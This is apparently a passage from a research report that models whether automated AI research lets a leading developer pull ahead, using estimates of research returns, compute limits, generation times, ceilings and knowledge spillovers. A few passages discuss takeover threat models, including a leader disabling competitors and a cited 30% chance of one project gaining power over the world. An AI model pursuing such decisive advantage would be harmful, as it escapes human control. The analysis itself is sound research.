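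Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and speeding up an engineer's tasks speeds up research by less, because research also needs compute. If AI had actually doubled productivity, the average return would be about 4% per point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the return changed along the way, and they expect it to be rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

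The threshold falls as r rises. It drops from 15% to about 11% if r is 1.39, and to about 8%, below the 9% estimate, at Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models. So the conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration depends on a fairly cautious choice of r as well as on staff surveys. It is still the more likely conclusion, given how generous the fourfold figure is.

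A developer can pass this test without gaining on its competitors. If it sells the model that raises research productivity, its competitors' researchers can become more productive too. A lead widens only if the extra productivity comes from a model the follower can't use, or from using the same model better. To measure this, one would compare research output at the leader and the follower before and after each new model, including models the leader keeps to itself.

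### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued in 2014 that AI self-improvement would slow down rather than accelerate. He thought the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the productivity of the minds designing it. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, an AI that is twice as intelligent faces a task four times as hard. Naam also pointed to Intel, where thousands of engineers had long used computers to design better chips without causing an intelligence explosion.

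In the squared version, the total work needed quadruples each time A doubles, while the AI workforce only doubles, so β is 2, λ is 1 and r is 0.5. Software then improves by the same absolute amount every month. A leader six months ahead keeps the same absolute gap, but its proportional lead shrinks steadily. An r of 0.5 is below the whole range for chess, language models and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision, though it is inside the wide range for reinforcement learning. The evidence therefore makes Naam's illustration unlikely, but it is consistent with an r somewhat below 1.

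Intel is a poor example of low returns, because r for chips is about 5 by the method used above. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Chan and colleagues note that such estimates of r count spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes them higher than an r for labour alone, but the value for chips would have to be much lower to fall below 1.

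A chip with twice as many transistors did not give Intel twice as many engineers, so chip design did not explode. In terms of the last calculation, x was very small. Naam's example is good evidence that a loop in which people still do most of the thinking can run for decades without exploding, even when returns are high. How far this applies to AI depends on how much of the work people still do, and that share appears to be falling quickly, based on Anthropic's figures for 2026.

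### Two hurdles instead of one

Tadepalli's model from the last section replaces the single r with two, one for capability and one for efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much output a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both r values are above 1. If capability lags, the tasks left to people slow overall progress. If efficiency lags, a fixed stock of hardware must be spread over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

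Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measures capability through METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to compute. Tadepalli then uses the completion times of METR's 96 test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If compute stayed fixed and only software improved, the share left to people would shrink by about two thirds a year.

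That gives capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are choices made to span the literature.

The finding that efficiency is the bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The high estimate for capability is questionable because it assumes that only length makes a task difficult for AI. Choosing which experiment to run may take a good researcher ten minutes and still be among the last things AI learns to do well. If people still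 have to do such short tasks, capability could be the bottleneck instead.

Tadepalli's result could matter substantially for leads, because more hardware can make up for less efficient software. A follower with twice the leader's compute for running AI can run an equally large AI workforce on software half as efficient. But the main efficiency estimate comes from the prices of open-weight models, so it measures how fast efficiency improves in models anyone can download. Showing that a leader pulls ahead would require knowing how fast efficiency improves inside the leading company and how long its methods take to reach the others.

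### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Historical estimates of r mostly use data from years when AI did little of the research. Newer evidence comes from inside two companies that now use AI heavily.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster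 growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The evidence also mostly concerns tasks with clear right answers, where AI improves fastest.

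If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, that requires 1.7 times the research effort if λ = 1 and three times if λ = 0.5. Both are below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that the reported gain is an overestimate.

The assessment provides little evidence about r, because it compares only two periods. Progress that jumped to 1.9 times its old speed and will stay there looks the same, so far, as progress that will be four times as fast next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why the difference matters. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is overall progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before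 AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r × x, and a third period of data, with figures for research effort, would help settle the question.

Anthropic's acceleration also doesn't show that its lead is growing. METR's estimate was 1.9-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Evidence about a lead would have to compare Anthropic with a named rival on the same measure over the same months. Anthropic wanted the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that followers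 could use what METR saw.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

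A faster fall in loss could come from a backlog of human ideas rather than from AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed its problems, it could apply two years of ideas together and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the bend in the curve coincides with that model. If this explanation is right, the steep stretch will end when the stored-up ideas and spare hardware run out, and it would be almost no evidence about the returns to automated research.

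To estimate r from the loss record, researchers would have to subtract the effect of extra training compute, convert the remainder into an efficiency gain, and compare that gain with the growth of research effort. That effort may have grown enormously. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew much faster than before, faster progress is compatible with ordinary returns. Such a period could also let researchers estimate λ and β separately. When growth is not steady, the percentage change in the growth rate of software quality equals λ times the growth of effort minus β times the growth of software quality, which gives a second equation in addition to the one from the steady years.

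Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A developer could therefore fall behind on loss while its finished models remain as capable as its competitors'.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. The two curves are a first step toward measuring a lead, but their levels are comparable only if both companies test on the same text. Even if they don't, the timing of a bend in each curve would be informative. If the follower's curve bends some months after the leader's, the follower is probably speeding up because of its own models, in which case the ratio gap grows, as described in the last section. If both curves bend in the same month, a shared cause such as new hardware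 or published methods is more likely.

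## Adding limits: compute, development time and ceilings

With r at 1.39, the growth equation takes the leader's software to infinity in month 19. Real developers would run into limits long before that. Experiments need chips, new models take time to train, and software can probably use a given chip only so efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI progress can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration temporarily, until some input runs short.

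A limit that applies equally to both developers leaves the calendar lag at six months, but it can stop the ratio gap from widening, or close it. Some limits apply unequally, because two developers with equally good software may own very different numbers of chips.

### Experiments need compute

So far, this report has treated compute only as the hardware that AI researchers run on. They also need compute to test their ideas, mostly by training trial models. Better software gives a developer more AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli's simulations leave out this use of compute, so they can't show whether the need for it would prevent an explosion.

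That depends on how far thinking can replace testing. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as when researchers with few chips can choose their experiments more carefully or run them on small models. They are complements if neither is much use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 when a job needs the two inputs in fixed proportions. Below a threshold of 1, a fixed amount of compute puts an upper limit on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. If compute and labour contribute equally at the start, effort can at most double when σ is 0.5, but can grow about 300-fold when σ is 0.89.

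Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They relied on the fact that when wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace people with compute will buy more compute per employee. σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when relative wages rise by 1%.

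They did this in two ways and got opposite answers. Counting raw compute, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models, because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and found a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements.

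The answers differ because calculation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, the price of a unit of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. That would be expected if compute and labor were substitutes, since companies would buy enough more of the cheaper input to raise its share of spending. But models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by the cost of experiments, the companies were spending a growing share on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

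Neither estimate is firm. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, the σ for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line. The estimate for large experiments is even less reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If that number really was constant and was the bottleneck, research effort did not grow for ten years. Yet software improved at a steady rate, which would mean that ideas hardly got harder to find. It seems more likely that experiments were not such a strict bottleneck.

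Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If compute were a strict bottleneck, they would progress 90% more slowly. But Forethought's own central guess is that 900 times as much research labour would make software progress only eight times as fast, so it still expects a shortage of compute, among other things, to cancel much of the benefit of the extra labour.

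### Who gains when chips are scarce

A developer with better software may have fewer chips than its rival. Suppose the follower has twice the leader's compute, labour and compute are substitutes, and λ and β have the values behind the r of 1.39. The leader's software then improves faster in percentage terms only if it is more than 12 times as good as the follower's, because the growth rate depends on compute to the power λ, or 1.40, but on software quality only to the power λ−β, or 0.39.

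Forethought's simulation assumes a σ of 1, with labour and experiments contributing equally. Its central values give an r of 1.2, so software progress accelerates. But the exponent on software quality is only 0.05, compared with 0.6 on compute, so the leader would need software about 4,000 times as good to outpace a follower with twice its compute.

If experiments are a strict bottleneck, no software lead is large enough. AI labour drops out of the equation and leaves

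growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(−β)

Better software now only means that the easy ideas are gone. As both developers slow down, the original difference in software matters less and less, and the ratio gap approaches

(leader's compute / follower's compute)^(λ/β)

If the leader and follower have equal compute, this ratio is 1 and the lead disappears. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a follower with twice the leader's compute ends up with software 2.6 times as good, however far behind it started. The follower can catch up quickly. If λ and β are both 1 and the leader needs a year to double its software quality, a follower with half the leader's software quality and three times its compute draws level in three months.

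AI quality could still matter if it changes how much a developer learns from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu assume that skill at extrapolating from small experiments to large models stays constant. If the leader's AI can learn from trial runs a thousandth the size of those the follower's AI needs, the leader can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. An AI better than any human researcher might well extrapolate better too, which makes the assumption doubtful just when the bottleneck would matter most.

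### Research that has to happen in order

More chips don't help with steps that must wait for earlier steps. But in the growth equation, enough researchers can make software improve at any speed, even if λ is small. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

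Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Research effort in the model is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from people to AI may greatly raise the number of researchers a project can use. But that number remains finite, and raising it further takes more research.

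If these methods keep pace with the AI workforce, r determines the outcome, as before. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. In Trammell's least explosive case, they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then speed up research once, after which the pace stays constant. If so, the ratio gap grows only until the follower has automated too, as in the earlier example of a speed-up that reaches the leader first.

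Limits on parallel work also make a compute advantage less valuable. If neither developer can make use of more AI researchers, the one with twice the chips gains nothing by running twice as many. It can run more series of experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten a series. The developer that coordinates its AI researchers best then has the advantage. Nobody knows how close developers are to this limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

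### How long a generation takes

The growth equation also assumes that an improvement speeds up research the moment someone finds it. In practice, a developer often has to train a new model first. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that takes about three months for a leading model, though adjusting a finished model is much quicker. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the length of one pass round the loop in which an AI system helps produce its successor.

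Ord proves that when progress comes in generations, capability can reach infinity on a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. If generations take a year, then six months, then three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, even though their lengths also shrink towards zero. Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. For example, a system that squares its capability every month grows very fast but never reaches infinity, because only finitely many months pass before any given date.

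Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, the leader's software does not become infinite in month 19, but progress and the ratio gap might still accelerate indefinitely.

Suppose the shortest possible generation is three months. A follower six months behind is then two generations behind, and the ratio gap is the factor by which the leader improved over its last two generations. If each generation doubles software quality, growth is exponential and the ratio gap stays at 4. But if better AI also makes each generation's improvement larger, so that software quality doubles, then triples, quadruples and quintuples, the ratio gap goes from 6 to 12 to 20. A minimum generation time stops the gap from widening only if the percentage gain per generation also stops rising. Ord considers a constant percentage gain quite plausible,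 but this is an assumption that doesn't follow from the minimum time.

On that assumption, Ord expects progress to accelerate while AI shortens the generations and then to settle into a much faster exponential. The ratio gap widens during the acceleration because a six-month lag spans more and more generations. The gap's eventual size depends on how short a generation can get.

| Shortest generation | Generations in a six-month lag | Ratio gap if each generation doubles software quality |
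|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |
| 1 week | 26 | 67 million |

The bottom row is probably too generous, because a week of work and training is unlikely to bring as large a gain as six months. Developers may also have to give up some capability to shorten each generation. In one version of its simulation, Forethought assumes that they use roughly one in six doublings from software improvements to make training faster. This barely changes the results, but it allows training time to keep halving whenever progress doubles in speed. Ord argues that the halving has to stop at some point.

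If gains per generation are equal, a follower with a shorter generation time would eventually overtake the leader. For example, a follower that needs two months per generation completes three generations in six months, while a leader that needs three months completes two. A follower that starts two generations behind would therefore catch up in a year. This gives developers a reason to use compute to train faster as well as to train larger models. Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require leading companies to report their generation times, which would also let outsiders see whether one company had become faster than the rest.

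In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how quickly a small difference in capability can grow when improvements take time to feed back into research. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between two developers is the logarithm of the ratio of their capabilities. Whether this difference grows depends on a "reproduction number", which equals r when the growth equation is written in Burtsev's terms. The difference can grow by at most a factor of r during each delay, and extra compute cannot raise this maximum unless it also shortens the delay.

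With r at 1.39 and no delay, the gap between the two developers, measured as a ratio, grows from 2 to 35 in 17 months. With the half-year delay that Burtsev uses as an example, it would reach only about 6. That figure is rough because the formula strictly applies only to small differences. A delay also only slows the widening, so the gap can still become enormous if nothing else limits it.

### When software nears a ceiling

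A ceiling closes the gap, as it would in Bostrom's example, if both developers face the same one. The ratio gap starts to shrink well before the leader reaches the ceiling, because r falls as improvements become harder to find.

Forethought's simulation includes a ceiling on software quality. Each doubling of quality lowers r by the same amount, until r is zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r drops to 1. That happens after about 17% of the possible doublings if r starts at 1.2, Forethought's central value, and after 58% if it starts at 2.4.

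The table below applies the same rule to the developers who automate their research in January and July. Software can improve 4,096-fold, or by 12 doublings. r starts at 2, λ is 0.5, and the first doubling takes three months. These values are for illustration only.

| Months after the leader automates | Leader's software | Follower's software | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 45 | 4.7 | 10 |
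| 18 | 680 | 45 | 15 |
| 24 | 2,760 | 680 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 4,096 | 2,760 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |

The leader's r reaches 1 in month 13, when its software has improved only about 64-fold. The ratio gap, which reflects the leader's last six months of progress, keeps widening for another four months, to about 16. For roughly eight months the leader's software is at least ten times as good as the follower's. A year and a half later the advantage is gone. It would have lasting consequences only if the leader used those eight months for something besides improving its software, such as disabling its competitors, as Bostrom's leader does.

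However, the two ceilings may differ. Ord lists several things that could stop progress, including the limits of intelligence itself, of neural networks and of silicon chips. These limits would be the same for everyone using the same technology. But progress could also stall because of missing training data or a weakness in the AI that began the process. In that case, a developer with other data or a better starting point could go further. Burtsev adds that a new kind of AI design could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration. If the leader found such a design first and kept it secret, the gap would open again.

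### How much room is left

Forethought estimates that when AI takes over AI research, the training efficiency of software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below its ceiling. The estimate starts with a comparison to human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, while the first AI able to do all AI research might take 10^28 to train. Allowing for errors in both figures, matching human learning would improve training efficiency by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

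Forethought then guesses that another four to ten orders of magnitude are possible beyond the brain. People see very little data for the size of their brains, and only a small part of it concerns their jobs. Signals in the brain are slow, and each connection between neurons can adjust only to what happens nearby. AI systems needn't share these limits. But the estimate for each is wide, and some of the gains may overlap. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or just under three orders of magnitude. Even the low end of Forethought's range would be more than twice as much progress on a logarithmic scale.

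Forethought ran its simulation many times with compute held fixed, each time drawing the initial speed-up, the distance to the ceiling, the returns to parallel labour and r at random from its estimates. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace took place within one year. In about 40%, three years of progress took place within four months. In about 20%, at least ten years of progress took place within one year.

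The simulation has only one developer, but it can be used to estimate the lead between developers who share nothing and have equal compute. In about 60% of runs, a follower one year behind would at some point trail by at least three years of progress at the old pace. In about 40%, so would a follower only four months behind. Forethought equates three years of progress with a thousandfold increase in training compute.

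These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Forethought notes that weaker AI may make many of the easy discoveries before full automation, in which case the simulation overstates the progress that comes afterward. The simulation's σ of 1 is also too optimistic if large experiments are a strict bottleneck. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out growth in compute, which would add to progress. The results still make an extreme lead look unlikely. Forethought expects progress to average thirty times today's pace over a year only with a major change in how AI works.

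### When chips join the loop

If software reaches a ceiling, whoever has more chips can run more AI. AI can also help improve chips and produce more of them, and Forethought argues that this would spread power more widely than a software explosion. The table gives its estimates for three explosions, each of which includes the loops in the rows above it. The chances don't account for obstacles such as regulation, and Forethought calls all the figures very rough.

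| What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement (orders of magnitude) | Who controls the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | Months | 50% | 12 | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms |
| Also research on chip technology | Many months | 75% | 18 | Also, indirectly, the companies that supply the chip industry |
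| Also all work in chip production | Years | 90% | 23 | Also mining, construction and energy companies |

In a software explosion, the developer already has the chips, algorithms and AI researchers it needs, so power could end up with one country or even one company. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips are. Once progress depends on better chips, it also requires companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Once it depends on building far more chips, influence shifts towards countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, according to Forethought.

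Hardware delays support this argument. A chip factory takes years to build, so a follower six months behind is only a fraction of a generation behind in chip production. In what Forethought calls the "bumpy" scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows, and further progress has to wait for hardware. If both developers have the same software ceiling, the follower has plenty of time to reach it during that wait. After that, their shares of the new chips matter more than who automated first.

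Broad participation at the start doesn't guarantee that leads stay small. Forethought thinks the explosion that includes chip production is the most likely to accelerate and has the most room to grow. Conditions therefore favor a widening ratio gap more than they do in an explosion of software alone, though the gap would widen over years instead of months. A country or alliance that had the whole chain, from mines to AI models, could eventually pull much further ahead of one that had to import its chips. The claim that power spreads is strongest for the early years, when nobody has the whole chain.

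*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts such loops into one economic model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help AI researchers and better AI helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, so it can accelerate even if r for software alone is below 1. In one simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

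In a column about the model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four economists explain that AI taking over 13% of tasks everywhere would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to hardware research have been so high. But the 13% figure relies on an assumption that rules out bottlenecks from work only people can do. The economists believe these bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Ord's theorem is another reason not to take the six years literally. If a factory takes two or three years to build, six years allow only two or three passes through the chip-production loop.

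The model describes a whole economy and does not separate AI developers into a leader and a follower, so its implications for a lead depend on who gets the benefits. If a chip company uses AI to design a better chip and sells it to both developers, the ratio gap between them stays the same, as in the earlier example of AI researchers that anyone can buy. A leader widens its lead only through the parts of the network whose improvements it can keep to itself.

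## Adding what followers learn from the leader

So far we have assumed that neither developer learns from the other. In practice, a follower reads the leader's papers, hires its former staff and pays to use its models. This speeds up the follower without slowing the leader, so the lead can shrink even if r is well above 1.

### How knowledge gets out

For years, most knowledge spread because developers published it. In the mid-2010s, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented new work at conferences, sometimes with the source code. Epoch AI discusses a comparison of older and newer language models in which two changes account for most of the gain in training efficiency. Competitors could learn about both for free from published papers. The first was the switch to the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and the second was a better balance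 between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind published in 2022.

The same paper is less useful to a follower with few chips. In that comparison, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in very small training runs and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times as large.

Employees who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. Suppliers can also spread knowledge, because a company that sells training data to several developers learns what each of them wants. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, according to Epoch AI.

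Followers can learn from the leader without any contact with its staff through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Epoch AI also suspects that most software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, distillation can transfer progress that no paper describes, because a strong model's answers are good training data. But a follower that only imitates the leader can approach the leader's level but not pass it.

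The best-known dispute over distillation concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even if DeepSeek did, it is unclear how much this helped it catch up, since it also had its own researchers and could read others' published work.

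Competitors can learn from a product even if they never train on its outputs. By using OpenAI's o1, for example, they could learn that a model does better on hard problems when it reasons at length before answering, and then look for their own way to build such a model. This kind of reverse engineering helps followers avoid unproductive lines of research.

Theft can close a gap at once. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be worth even more to a developer with the chips to run them. In March 2023, soon after Meta began giving approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. If a follower steals the leader's newest model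 and takes three months to put it to work, the follower is then three months behind, however large the lag was before.

### Would an AI's discoveries help anyone else?

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson (2008, *Engelbart as UberTool?*) compared self-improving AI with the work of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements in addition to a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

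Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better text editing saves typing, but it doesn't improve the brain that thinks of what to type. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive raises its overall speed by only 0.5%. This explains well why Engelbart didn't pull ahead, but it also supports Hanson's point that a small team depends on everyone else. An AI would escape that dependence only if it made most of its own progress.

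Yudkowsky expected an early lead to reinforce itself, because AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. If two AIs form their own concepts of an apple, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". He thought improvements to one AI's code would be just as hard to transfer. Hanson answered that new technologies often start out in many incompatible forms and then converge on a standard, as cars did. Developers who share a standard can use each other's improvements, and a developer working alone rarely keeps up. Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%.

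Hanson has proved more accurate about designs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart by companies in different countries, don't look very different as algorithms. Yudkowsky was more accurate about learned knowledge. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions had been better, one commenter thought it was still close to impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge, except by training on outputs. But training on outputs is a large exception, because it doesn't require the models to have the same design.

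Hanson also argued from history that being first has mattered less with each major transition. Almost no descendants of other lineages remained after the first modern humans spread. When farming spread, only about 20–50% of the later population in the regions he cites came from the invading farmers, and the rest from locals who had learned to farm. He estimated that Western Europeans, who industrialised first, gained less than a factor of 2.5 in descendants relative to others, though they gained more in wealth. He attributed this trend mainly to information becoming easier to copy. But copying industrial methods took decades, and an AI follower may have only months.

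### A rule for catching up

The growth equation can include spillovers by means of a rule from economics. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps (1966) modelled how technology spreads by assuming that the further a user is behind the best available technology, the faster it catches up. Applied to the two AI developers, the rule is

follower's growth rate = growth rate from its own research + μ × ln(ratio gap)

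The catch-up rate, μ (mu), is the fraction of the remaining logarithmic gap that spillovers close each month. Halving that gap cuts the ratio between leader and follower from 4 to 2, or from 2 to about 1.4. Combining all the channels into one number is crude, but it shows how fast they have to work.

Spillovers pull the developers together while the leader's better AI pulls them apart. If the gap is small, a leader whose software is 1% better has a growth rate that is (λ−β)% higher. The lead therefore grows only if

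(λ−β) × leader's growth rate > μ

If r is below 1, the left side is negative and the ratio gap shrinks even without spillovers. With λ at 1.40, β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the leader's software starts out improving at 13.5% a month. Multiplying by 0.39 gives 5.3% a month, so the gap shrinks at first if spillovers alone would halve it in less than about 13 months. The required spillover rate rises with the leader's speed. Once progress is ten times as fast, around month 17, spillovers have to halve the gap in about 1.3 months.

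The table applies the full rule, without the small-gap approximation, to the developers who start six months apart.

| Months from now | Ratio gap without spillovers | Ratio gap if spillovers halve it every 6 months | Calendar lag in that case | Ratio gap if spillovers halve it every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 months | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 months | 1.1 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 months | 1.03 |
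| 17 | 35 | 2.1 | 3 weeks | 1.02 |

With spillovers that halve the gap every six months, the leader's relative software advantage shrinks until about month 11 and then grows again. The calendar lag falls throughout, because the follower gets through each stage faster than the leader did. By month 17 the follower is three weeks behind, but the leader's relative software advantage is slightly larger than at the start.

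This combination is only an illustration, because the field-wide estimates of λ and β already include some sharing between developers, and nobody has measured μ for AI developers. Its main result is that a catch-up rate that easily limits the gap today can become too slow to do so if research accelerates but copying does not.

### Does copying speed up too?

If the catch-up rate rose in proportion to the leader's growth rate, both sides of the inequality would rise together, and spillovers that initially halve the gap every six months would keep closing it. Whether spillovers speed up probably depends on how the knowledge spreads. AI can read papers, test published methods and generate training data at the pace of automated research, but people won't change jobs ten times as often, and spies will still need time to gain access.

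Automation might even weaken some of the channels through which followers learn from the leader. If AI makes most of the discoveries, fewer employees will know how the latest model works, and those who leave will have less to pass on. But the weights of an AI that can do research are a better target for thieves, who could run copies of it as a research workforce.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly even if AI sped progress up to 10 to 100 times its pace during the Industrial Revolution, because the people and institutions would be much the same as now. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but an entire economy is much harder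 to seal off than one AI project. Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies using everyone else's published ideas while hiding their own. He put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

In his later correction, Kokotajlo also considers a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets 90% from public research. Most of the leader's acceleration then comes from public research, which speeds up its follower equally. The leader's lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

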